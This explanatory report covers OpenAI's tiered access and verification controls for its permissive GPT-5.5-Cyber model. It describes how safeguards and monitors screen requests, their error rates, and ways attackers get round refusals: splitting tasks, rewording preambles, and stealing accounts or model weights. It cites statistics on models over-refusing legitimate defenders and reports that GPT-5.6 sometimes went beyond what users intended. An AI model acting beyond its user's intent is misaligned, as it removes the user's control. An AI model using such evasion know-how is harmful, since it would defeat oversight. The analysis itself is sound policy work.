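# Tiered access and verification controls for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber preview

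## What OpenAI released in May 2026 and why it restricted access

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests about computer security. OpenAI released it on 7 May 2026 as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. GPT-5.5 had gone on general release on 23 April. On 30 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the cyber version to "critical cyber defenders" in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reproduced.

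OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the preview as part of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a programme begun in February 2026. Under TAC, OpenAI reduces cyber-related blocks for defenders it has verified and keeps the standard restrictions for everyone else.

### Basic security terms

The US standards agency NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation that someone could exploit or accidentally trigger. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known flaw a unique number. OpenAI's May demonstration used CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in React Server Components, which is part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server.

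An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the vulnerability is real, usually by doing something harmless, such as making the server report which operating system it runs. Defenders need proofs of concept because repeating the attack after installing a patch is a good way to check that the patch works.

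In a penetration test, an organisation hires or assigns people to attack its own systems. NIST's *penetration testing* entry notes that such tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data, with the same tools attackers use. A red team differs from real intruders mainly in having permission. It plays the attacker in this kind of exercise, often over a longer period, while a blue team defends.

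Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. The provider establishes who a customer is and how risky they are before giving them a service.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Security work of this sort is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the OpenAI post that opened the programme, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A program's maintainer could type this in order to fix the flaws before anyone else finds them. An intruder who has stolen a company's source code could type the same request, falsely calling the code their own.

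A rule that looks only at the words of a request cannot distinguish the maintainer from the intruder, because their requests are identical. Blocking the request leaves the maintainer without help, while allowing it gives the intruder a list of weak points. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls the first error an over-refusal and the second an under-refusal. Attackers can also exploit under-refusals by splitting a task that any model would refuse into ordinary-looking questions and assembling the answers themselves. Wybitul proposes refusing such grey-zone requests by default and allowing them for users with checked credentials. The proposal is conceptual and uses examples from biology, but TAC has much the same structure.

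*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that a simpler repair, letting users explain themselves, could increase refusals. The study used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student blue teams defend live systems against professional red teams, so every request was legitimate. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing an attack word such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of those without one. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student stated that the work was authorised, against 11.6% of those without that statement. Rewriting the authorised prompts without the statement lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models refused half of the prompts that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation.

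Those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) all date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted evasive or generic answers as refusals, so the percentages do not show current refusal rates. The underlying problem remains, because any attacker can also write "I'm on the blue team" in a prompt.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder and Segal, with colleagues mostly at the security company Irregular, report that three leading models refused a request and then complied when the same request had a different preamble. They respond to this same weakness differently, proposing that models ignore stated intent and judge a request's technical substance, weighing how far an answer advances an attack against how much it helps defence. On their scale, scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to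 an attack, scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing an exploit for any vulnerability found contributes a good deal. Finding exposed targets on the internet and running the exploit against them amounts to nearly the whole attack.

This works well at the ends of the scale. A model can help with the syntax errors and refuse the mass attack regardless of who is asking. The problem is in the middle, where a defender testing a patch and an intruder breaking in need the same exploit. A policy based only on content must give both people the same answer. Linder and colleagues themselves consider scoring single requests necessary but insufficient, because attackers can split their work across many of them.

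This difficulty affects OpenAI's categories. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for the programming model with which TAC began, separates high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, from harmful actions, meaning those that enable unauthorised or destructive activity on other people's systems. Authorisation depends on contracts and ownership, which can seldom be established from the text of a prompt.

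The same document shows how hard the sorting is. OpenAI tested a monitor, a separate AI model that classifies the risk of prompts and answers, on examples chosen for their difficulty. The monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those categories. OpenAI had tuned it to miss fewer such prompts, which meant accepting more false alarms. Error rates on everyday traffic would be different.

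### From the February pilot to the May preview

OpenAI launched TAC as a pilot on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. High is the lower of two thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, below Critical. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out.

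Under the first access control, any logged-in user had the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. Only people who frequently used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep them. Researchers and teams who wanted an even more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme.

On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers and put a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at the top. This was a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI planned to extend TAC to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that earlier models had refused some dual-use questions from some of OpenAI's security partners. It described the new policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most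 sensitive capabilities.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in its April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It argued that risk depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access the user has. Access should therefore depend on who is using the system and how they are using it. OpenAI wants to base these decisions on "clear, objective criteria", including strong KYC and identity verification, and to automate them over time. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI policy paper from the same month, sets out the principle that "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting", and applies it to security commitments, monitoring and conditions on use as well.

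The policy paper rejects both unrestricted release and limiting such models to a handful of chosen organisations. The second approach was close to that of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which at the time gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release. OpenAI argued that attackers would not wait, that existing models already helped them, and that comparable capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world. On that view, the sensible course is to equip as many trustworthy defenders as possible while the lead lasts.

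The argument is reasonable, but if capable models spread as fast as OpenAI expects, restricting one company's model will only delay attackers, and the benefit depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime. The May preview is also somewhat at odds with the case for broad access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios, but three weeks later OpenAI gave one class of defenders access before the rest.

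OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between those two announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) rated the model High in cybersecurity, a step up from GPT-5.4 but short of Critical. The company also applied stricter classifiers, the software that screens requests and answers, to ordinary users, and conceded that some might find them annoying at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) restricts large-scale automated vulnerability research and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together to members of TAC, although OpenAI acknowledged that both could speed up defenders' work.

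This changed the purpose of verification. Wybitul points out that verification leaves legitimate users no worse off if it only gives access to help the provider would otherwise refuse. Once the provider also withdraws help that people could previously get, legitimate users must verify or lose it. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI relaxed the rules for verified defenders and tightened them for everyone else.

The 7 May preview completed a three-tier scheme. GPT-5.5 with default settings has the standard safeguards and is for general work, including ordinary programming. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified defenders fewer blocks on tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the most permissive tier, with stronger verification and account controls. It is for authorised red teaming, penetration testing and similar specialised work.

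OpenAI said it trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the general model already had the relevant skills. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. In May, OpenAI was therefore mainly restricting access to a model that refuses fewer requests. Keeping that model from attackers does little if they can prompt GPT-5.5 to get around its refusals, so the restriction is only as useful as the safeguards on the lower tiers.

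### Questions for anyone building such a gate

The designer of a scheme like this must first decide what each tier unlocks and which requests stay blocked even for the most trusted users. They must then decide what evidence shows that a person or organisation is a genuine defender, and who should get access first when the provider cannot check everyone at once. Approved accounts are worth stealing, so the designer must also decide how their owners should secure them. Finally, the provider needs a way to detect when users go outside their approved scope, meaning the systems and kinds of work for which they may use the model, and a plan for responding.

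Anyone judging the scheme will ask whether determined attackers still get through, and how much time and work the checks add for honest defenders. The answers will change, because each stronger model raises the question of where to draw the tiers. OpenAI has already redrawn them once, and since August 2026 it has run TAC as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Another question is how these checks compare with earlier know-your-customer rules for dual-use AI.

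## Deciding what each tier unlocks

OpenAI can stop a security request at two levels. In a model-level refusal, the model declines because OpenAI trained it to. A system-level safeguard is separate software that screens requests and answers, and it can block them even when the model doesn't refuse. The difference matters for designing tiers because OpenAI can loosen the safeguard for one account without changing it for others, but changing what the model refuses usually requires training another version.

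### What the model declines

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive actions, such as deploying malware, stealing login details or copying data out of someone else's network. The model sometimes gives a "safe completion" instead of refusing outright. OpenAI uses this term in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card for the most helpful answer the model can give without the high-risk part.

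This training is imprecise. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 complied with policy in 92.8% of difficult cases from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. It complied in 97.5% of synthetic cases, which OpenAI added to cover rarer situations. OpenAI chose challenging and ambiguous examples, so these are not the rates for ordinary use. The trained layer alone still failed in about one in fourteen of the difficult real cases, which is a good reason to add a second layer around it.

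### How the two-stage monitor works

For GPT-5.5, the second layer is a monitor that runs while people use the model. The OpenAI system card describes it in these steps:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. It makes no judgement about danger. If the content is about something else, the monitor does nothing more.
2. If the content does concern cybersecurity, it goes to a reasoning model, which works out where the answer belongs in OpenAI's threat taxonomy, if anywhere.
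3. If the taxonomy rates that kind of answer as high-risk, the monitor blocks it.

OpenAI presumably splits the work because a reasoning model is too slow and costly to run on every message. As a result, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. For the February version of the monitor, OpenAI set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling real traffic. In a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the high-risk or harmful answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in those categories. The GPT-5.5 system card gives no matching figures for the April version.

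The taxonomy includes harmful actions, high-risk dual-use work, and a low-risk category for legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual-use work can include using attack toolkits against well-defended systems, as long as it doesn't involve stealing data, deploying malware or causing damage.

The line between high-risk work and harmful actions depends partly on who owns the target. For example, the taxonomy lists chained exploitation of a third party's system as a harmful action. But under the GPT-5.5 rules, developing a chained exploit is also dual-use work that a TAC member may do, even though the technique can be identical.

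OpenAI uses the monitor to block users outside TAC from chained exploit development and large-scale automated vulnerability research. It chose to restrict these two activities after capability tests suggested they were where GPT-5.5 might help attackers most.

OpenAI also asked advisers from its Cyber Frontier Risk Council where the safeguards might hinder legitimate defenders. The advisers said that many authorised research tasks should stay available when they involve owned, open-source or laboratory systems and produce only defensive outputs, such as a reproduced crash or a tested patch. They considered some more advanced work too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders, including the owners of the systems concerned and emergency response teams. This division is sensible, but it is only partly enforceable from the text of a conversation. A monitor can distinguish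 a patch from an exploit and recognise well-known open-source code, but it usually cannot determine whether a private codebase belongs to the person who pasted it in.

OpenAI has changed its response to detections several times. In February, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. With GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI stopped switching models and began blocking individual messages for customers outside TAC with Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts and outputs. For other customers, OpenAI relied on monitoring and later action against accounts.

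The standard safeguards became much stricter in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can interrupt an answer. OpenAI said in its preview of GPT-5.6 that, in higher-risk cases, the system may pause the output while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. It also said the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI accepted that this would inconvenience some harmless users and gave them an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. The stricter defaults made trusted access more valuable to defenders, even where its own rules stayed the same.

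### The three tiers of May 2026

The table follows the breakdown that OpenAI published with the preview on 7 May.

| Tier | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard safeguards | General use, software development and other knowledge work |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | More precise safeguards for verified defenders in authorised environments | Secure code review, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, and checking patches |
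| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May preview) | Most permissive behaviour, with stronger verification and account-level controls | Authorised red teaming, penetration testing and controlled validation |

OpenAI expected the middle tier to handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work and recommended starting there. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for teams whose authorised work still met refusals at that tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reported that early testers had used it to automate red-team exercises on infrastructure systems and to confirm severe vulnerabilities. Approval for the middle tier did not include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI's June help page said might require additional approval and controls.

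The boundaries between the rows are less sharp than the table makes them look. The May announcement put secure code review in the middle tier, while the June help page listed it, along with patching and threat modelling, as work for default GPT-5.5. Both can be right, because a developer can ask the default model to look for mistakes in a file and may need trusted access only to prove that a mistake is exploitable. Applicants should therefore judge which tier they need by the most sensitive step in the work, since the name of the job is a poor guide.

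Verified defenders do not get everything. OpenAI said that its safeguards would continue to block malicious activity by TAC users, and gave these examples:

- credential theft, meaning the stealing of passwords and other login secrets;
- stealth, or hiding from the target's security tools;
- persistence, or keeping a way back into a system after the first break-in;
- malware deployment;
- exploitation of third-party systems.

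Some of these are hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose. A red team imitating a skilled intruder will often try to avoid detection and keep its foothold, with the client's permission. In February, OpenAI listed investigating ways to evade detection among the uses that TAC supports. Presumably the distinction is between testing an organisation's alarms at its request and hiding from one that does not know about the intrusion, but the list does not include this distinction. The May announcement also has only one list for the whole programme, so it is unclear how much more GPT-5.5-Cyber will do during an authorised exercise. Anyone copying the scheme would do well to give reviewers and users written examples of what each restriction allows and forbids.

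### One vulnerability at three levels of access

OpenAI illustrated the tiers with two requests about CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in React Server Components. The first was for a documented proof of concept, and the second was for the model to try it on a live target.

OpenAI showed two possible results when a user of default GPT-5.5 makes the first request. In one, a system-level safeguard replaces the answer with a notice that the chat has been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk and a suggestion to join TAC. In the other, the model declines to write the exploit but offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions or a document explaining the fix. This second result is a safe completion, which comes from the model's training.

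With TAC, GPT-5.5 wrote the proof of concept, created a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it against, documented how to fix the flaw and offered to add a patched version for comparison. A defender could do all of this on their own computer without touching anyone else's system.

The second request asked the model to run the test against a live website, represented by a placeholder address, and prove success by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with TAC declined the live test and offered to help the user find out whether systems they owned were exposed, update the affected software and plan a check that did not use an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a workflow for running the live test and recording the result. The successful run that OpenAI printed was against a vulnerable test service, so the example shows that the model would prepare a live attack and could break into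 a practice target, but not that it broke into the live website.

Moving from the default to the middle tier mainly relaxes the system-level safeguard, since OpenAI describes TAC as reducing classifier refusals. This does not fully explain the first request, because the default model sometimes declined it even when no classifier intervened. The trained refusal may be inconsistent for a request like this, or OpenAI may also signal to the model that the user is approved. The announcement does not settle this.

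The top tier uses a different model from the middle tier. GPT-5.5 with TAC answered the live-target request with what looks like another safe completion, and no flag appeared, so switching off the rest of the filter would probably not have changed the answer. OpenAI needed a version of GPT-5.5 with different training to get a different answer.

In the published example, GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with the second request even though it contained no evidence that the user owned the website or had permission to test it. OpenAI says its safeguards block the exploitation of third-party systems, but the model can't tell from an address in a prompt whether the site's owner has agreed to a test. At this tier, much of the assurance has to come from outside the conversation, through vetting customers and limiting their approved scope.

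### What the completion rates measure

In August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and published its first direct comparison of how often different tiers answer sensitive requests. Blue reduces blocks on certain general models, while Red adds specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests about advanced work, including developing exploit chains, bypassing login checks and gaining higher privileges than a user should have.

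| Model and access | Layers in force | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model's trained refusals and system-level guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | General model's trained refusals, without those guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Model trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Newer model trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

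Removing the outer guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the rate by half a percentage point. The model's trained refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking of these requests, and only a separately trained model changed the rate much.

The test covers the kind of work for which OpenAI built the Red tier, not the code reviews, malware analysis and incident investigations that Daybreak Blue is for. The outer guardrails may well be the main obstacle in that work, so the results do not show that Blue is almost useless. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been experiencing high refusal rates across the leading AI models. A fair test of Blue would use a sample of those defenders' everyday requests, but OpenAI has not published such a test alongside these figures.

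The rate measures willingness. A model that responds with an exploit that fails still responds, and OpenAI used other tests to find out how well its models do the work. The results were mixed:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits.
- It did worse than Sol on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, which OpenAI put down to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.
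- On ExploitBench, a harder test that involves building a full exploit for V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, Sol with Daybreak Blue did best at the standard length. The gap narrowed when OpenAI gave the agents twice as many turns.

The ExploitBench result is surprising given the 2.0%. The model refused nearly every request in the refusal test, but it evidently did not refuse to develop an exploit when the task was presented as a benchmark in an isolated environment. Refusal seems to depend a good deal on how a task is presented, so a rate from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

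The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the jump from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber as a change in compliance more than in intelligence. That is a reasonable reading of the completion rate, but it leaves out that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at specialised tasks, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploit chains.

A higher rate does not always mean a better model, since a model that helped everybody with everything would score 100%. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of prompts, explain the grading or include a matching set of requests that the model should refuse. The 95.0% rate benefits a thief using an authorised researcher's account as much as it benefits the researcher.

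One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a tool that would get past the password-store prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome, which can let someone into an account without its password. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both configurations of Sol refused. A penetration tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take from a laptop, but a thief could also use it to steal credentials. The sample prompt includes no purpose or authorisation that would distinguish the two uses. OpenAI had said in May that its safeguards would keep blocking credential theft. Either it changed what it blocks between May and August, or it treats writing the tool and stealing with it as different things.

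The 57.3% may also be too high or too low for the May preview, because it may come from a later version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version and described the earlier one as an "initial permissive-only preview". OpenAI published the August figures without specifying which version it tested. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the August launch, gave June as the release date of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI tested the full version.

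The May preview mainly offered fewer refusals, while the June version was more capable as well. From June, people excluded from the top tier therefore had a less capable model as well as fewer permissions. The June version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

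If 57.3% is roughly right for the June version, OpenAI's most permissive model was still not answering more than two in five of these requests from vetted users. OpenAI said it made GPT-5.6-Cyber in response to security researchers' complaints about persistent refusals. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that the new model took less than a day to do work that its predecessors had failed to do over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps was one of OpenAI's early-access partners, and Atkinson's account does not separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of better skills.

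### Lifting a filter or training a separate model

OpenAI's tiers use two methods, each suited to a different part of the problem. The first keeps the general model and removes or loosens the filter around it. This is flexible because the setting is tied to the account and doesn't change the model. If a user turns out to be untrustworthy, OpenAI can restore the standard safeguards for that user alone. It can also extend the arrangement to a new general model without first training a cyber version.

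By November 2026 OpenAI had made access even more finely adjustable. According to its help page, approval alone does not reduce refusals. An administrator must first enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, users must then turn on a switch that is off by default, and software developers can choose the level of access for each request. An engineer can therefore write ordinary code under the standard safeguards and relax them only for a task that needs it. This is worth copying because it shortens the time in which a mistake or a borrowed session can do harm.

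However, lifting a filter can only uncover what the model is already willing to do, as the half-point difference between Sol's two completion rates suggests. It also weakens security, because someone who steals an account with the filter lifted faces mainly the model's trained refusals, instead of both the refusals and the filter. The remaining protection depends on how much OpenAI has lifted, and its descriptions vary. In May it wrote of "more precise safeguards" for TAC. In August it announced that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails" from GPT-5.6 Sol, but its November help page says that most existing safeguards still apply to Blue. These descriptions are compatible if OpenAI removed the cyber filters and kept its other controls, but someone judging the scheme would want to know which checks still run.

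The second method, training a separate permissive model, allows work that the first cannot, and it also gives OpenAI another model to protect. OpenAI can quickly cut off one customer's access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it must keep unapproved users out for as long as the model exists, wherever it is available. By November, a version of GPT-5.6-Cyber was also available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Theft of the model would be worse than theft of an account, because a thief with the model's files could run it without OpenAI's filters or monitoring and would have fewer refusals to remove.

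Separate models take more work to maintain. OpenAI had to assess GPT-5.6-Cyber against its Preparedness Framework before release, and found that it reached the High threshold but not Critical. Specialised training can also make a model worse at related work, as it did with vulnerability reporting. General models also soon overtake older specialised ones. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on the vulnerability-reporting test less than two months after the latter's full release.

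Under both methods, an AI agent working with reduced safeguards may do damage that its user never asked for, even when that user is honest. OpenAI acknowledged that reduced safeguards add risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In July it had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, although this was still rare. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, define which systems and actions are authorised, and have risky actions reviewed before they take effect. Without those controls, a permissive tier relies on the agent to stay within limits that its user may never have stated.

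A designer can combine both methods by putting a filter around a permissive model. OpenAI says some safeguards can still block a request even with Daybreak Red. In June, it also said it would work with enterprise customers to give its safeguards more information about the specific systems those customers operate or protect. A filter with that information could let a water company's security team test the company's own servers but block the same test on anyone else's. This would address the main weakness in the live-target example, where nothing in the request connected the user to the target, but it would depend on OpenAI knowing who the customer is and which systems they control.

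## Verifying individuals and organisations

OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, companies and governments, and collects different evidence about each type of applicant. The route also limits which tiers an applicant can get. By November 2026, OpenAI let individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, while organisations could also apply for Daybreak Red.

### How individuals apply

Individuals apply on a dedicated page of the ChatGPT website. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote in April that the check involves a photo of a government-issued identity document, processed by Persona. Persona also runs identity checks for LinkedIn, Roblox and other online services.

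OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives the company's general rules for identity checks, which are not specific to TAC. Applicants need an original, physical, unexpired document showing their full name, date of birth and photograph, such as a passport, driving licence, national identity card or residence permit. They sometimes also need a selfie to compare with it. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital identity cards. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. This limit presumably makes it harder to sell verified accounts or to return under a new one after a ban.

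By late November OpenAI had added conditions that applicants must meet before the identity check. They must have an eligible paid plan, set up stronger login protection and be at least 18. Daybreak is also not available in every region.

Very little of this verification concerns computer security. OpenAI may ask applicants about their capabilities and planned work, but it publishes no requirement that an individual hold a security qualification, have an employer or show previous research. Under the published rules, so far as they go, a "verified defender" who applies alone is someone whose identity OpenAI has confirmed and whom it has found no reason to reject. That may be enough for Daybreak Blue, which keeps the general model's trained refusals, but it would be weak grounds for giving someone a model that writes live attacks.

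### How companies and governments apply

Companies at first went through OpenAI's staff. By June they could use a request form, to which OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the programme's help page, provided a link. They can now apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee may start the application, but an administrator of the company's account must approve and submit it. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the current procedure:

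1. The organisation fills in an intake form.
2. Persona emails the contact named on the form and asks them to complete a Know Your Business check, the equivalent of KYC for companies.
3. OpenAI carries out its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
4. OpenAI decides whether the organisation qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both, and confirms which users, models and accounts the approval covers.

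Under OpenAI's general rules, a business check can include comparing the applicant's details with official company or tax records, examining documents and screening for risk. OpenAI may also ask for proof that the person applying has authority to act for the organisation. In August it told companies that it would also check that person's identity document.

The scheme also relies heavily on contract terms. OpenAI published the August terms in English on its form *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, whose introduction is in Lithuanian. The customer guarantees that its answers are true and promises to report any important change, and a false answer is a material breach of the agreement. The customer may give access only to its own staff. If a third party makes a claim against OpenAI over misuse of the approved credentials, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual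 limits on its liability. The person who submits the form also declares that they have authority to sign and have taken reasonable care to check the answers.

At first, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By August OpenAI had written extra terms for a government version of the programme, and by November governments had their own application form. The extra terms allow access only for defensive work for an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. Contractors may use the access only for that work, so a defence company can't use it to test its commercial products.

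The first question on the company form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government body or is applying in direct support of one. This matters because some governments employ people to break into foreign networks as well as to defend their own. The terms forbid offensive operations, but confirming that an applicant works for a government agency does not show whether they attack networks or defend them.

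### The extra step for GPT-5.5-Cyber

Approval for TAC did not automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. When OpenAI introduced the model's predecessor in April, it said existing members could express interest in higher tiers if they were willing to "further authenticate themselves as legitimate cyber defenders". In practice, they had to fill in another form. Willison thought the extra application made the scheme feel much like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, despite OpenAI's emphasis on democratic access.

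In May, OpenAI did not explain what the "stronger verification" for GPT-5.5-Cyber involved. It could have meant more documents, an interview, references from clients or a closer reading of the application. The June help page was no more specific, but it said that buying a contract would not guarantee access.

OpenAI kept this separation when it renamed the tiers. In August it told customers that neither TAC approval nor existing access to GPT-5.5-Cyber would carry over to Daybreak Red. By November it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to customers who already had it.

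Someone copying the scheme can therefore learn that the top tier needs a second decision, but not how to make it. This gap is serious because a wrong approval for that tier's model would do the most harm.

### Which criteria are public

OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The table separates what an applicant could read in advance, mostly under the November rules, from what OpenAI leaves to its own judgement.

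| Factor | Published rules | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Accepted documents, a minimum age of 18 and one account per person | Few matters, apart from disputed or unclear documents |
| Trust | A paid plan and secure login for individuals; business verification for companies | Which other signals count, and how much |
| Risk | No access in some regions | What makes an applicant too risky |
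| Intended use | Authorised, defensive and internal work | Whether the description is convincing, and which tier the work needs |
| Benefit to the ecosystem | None | The whole assessment |

For identity, OpenAI has mostly kept its April promise of "clear, objective criteria". A person can see from the rules that their passport qualifies and expect the same treatment as anyone else with a valid passport. For the other factors, OpenAI's help pages give no thresholds, weights or examples of accepted and refused applications. The August terms also let OpenAI suspend a customer or demand more documents at its "sole discretion".

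The last factor in the table fits the promise least. A careful tester at a three-person firm is no more dangerous than one at a large security vendor, but the vendor can protect far more people with the same access. A provider that can serve only some applicants can reasonably consider how many people each would protect, but this is a way of rationing access and has nothing to do with whether an applicant is trustworthy. Small firms would have a better idea of their chances if OpenAI assessed trustworthiness and priority separately and told rejected applicants which assessment they had failed.

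There is a case for some secrecy, because forgers would adapt if a provider published exactly how it spots a forged passport. That argument is much weaker for a rule about what kind of organisation qualifies. Automating the decisions, as OpenAI hopes to do, would not solve the problem of undisclosed rules, because software can apply the same rule to everyone without applicants knowing what it is.

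### Identity, authorisation and intent

OpenAI said in May that wider access would need more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Intent is a further question, because a person with every permission may still plan to keep what they find and sell it. Each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
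|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | A real person with this name applied | Whether they work in security, what they may test and who uses the account later |
| Business records and an administrator's approval | The organisation exists, and someone in charge of its account supports the application | Whether the organisation is honest, and which outside systems it may test |
| Client contract or proof of ownership | The applicant may test the listed systems for a stated period | Whether each later request stays within the list |
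| Signed declaration | The applicant has promised defensive use and accepted legal responsibility | Whether the promise is sincere |

Identity is the easiest of these to establish, and OpenAI's checks concentrate on it. Unlike a passport, an administrator's approval links a person to an employer who will share the blame for any misuse.

Authorisation is harder to verify. A provider can check that an applicant controls a website by asking them to place a code on it. To check a contract, the provider would have to read the document and perhaps telephone the client for each new job. OpenAI's published onboarding steps include neither check. Instead, OpenAI requires customers to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and makes them responsible for following this rule.

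No document proves intent, and a criminal will sign a declaration of good purpose as readily as a hospital's security team. The declaration's value depends on the identity check behind it. A signature from a known person at a registered company gives OpenAI someone to ban, sue or report, which should deter people with a career or a business to lose. It will do little to deter someone using a shell company or a stolen identity, or operating from a country where no one is likely to pursue them.

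OpenAI acknowledges these limits on its application form, saying that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside its other safeguards.

### A tester with the wrong target

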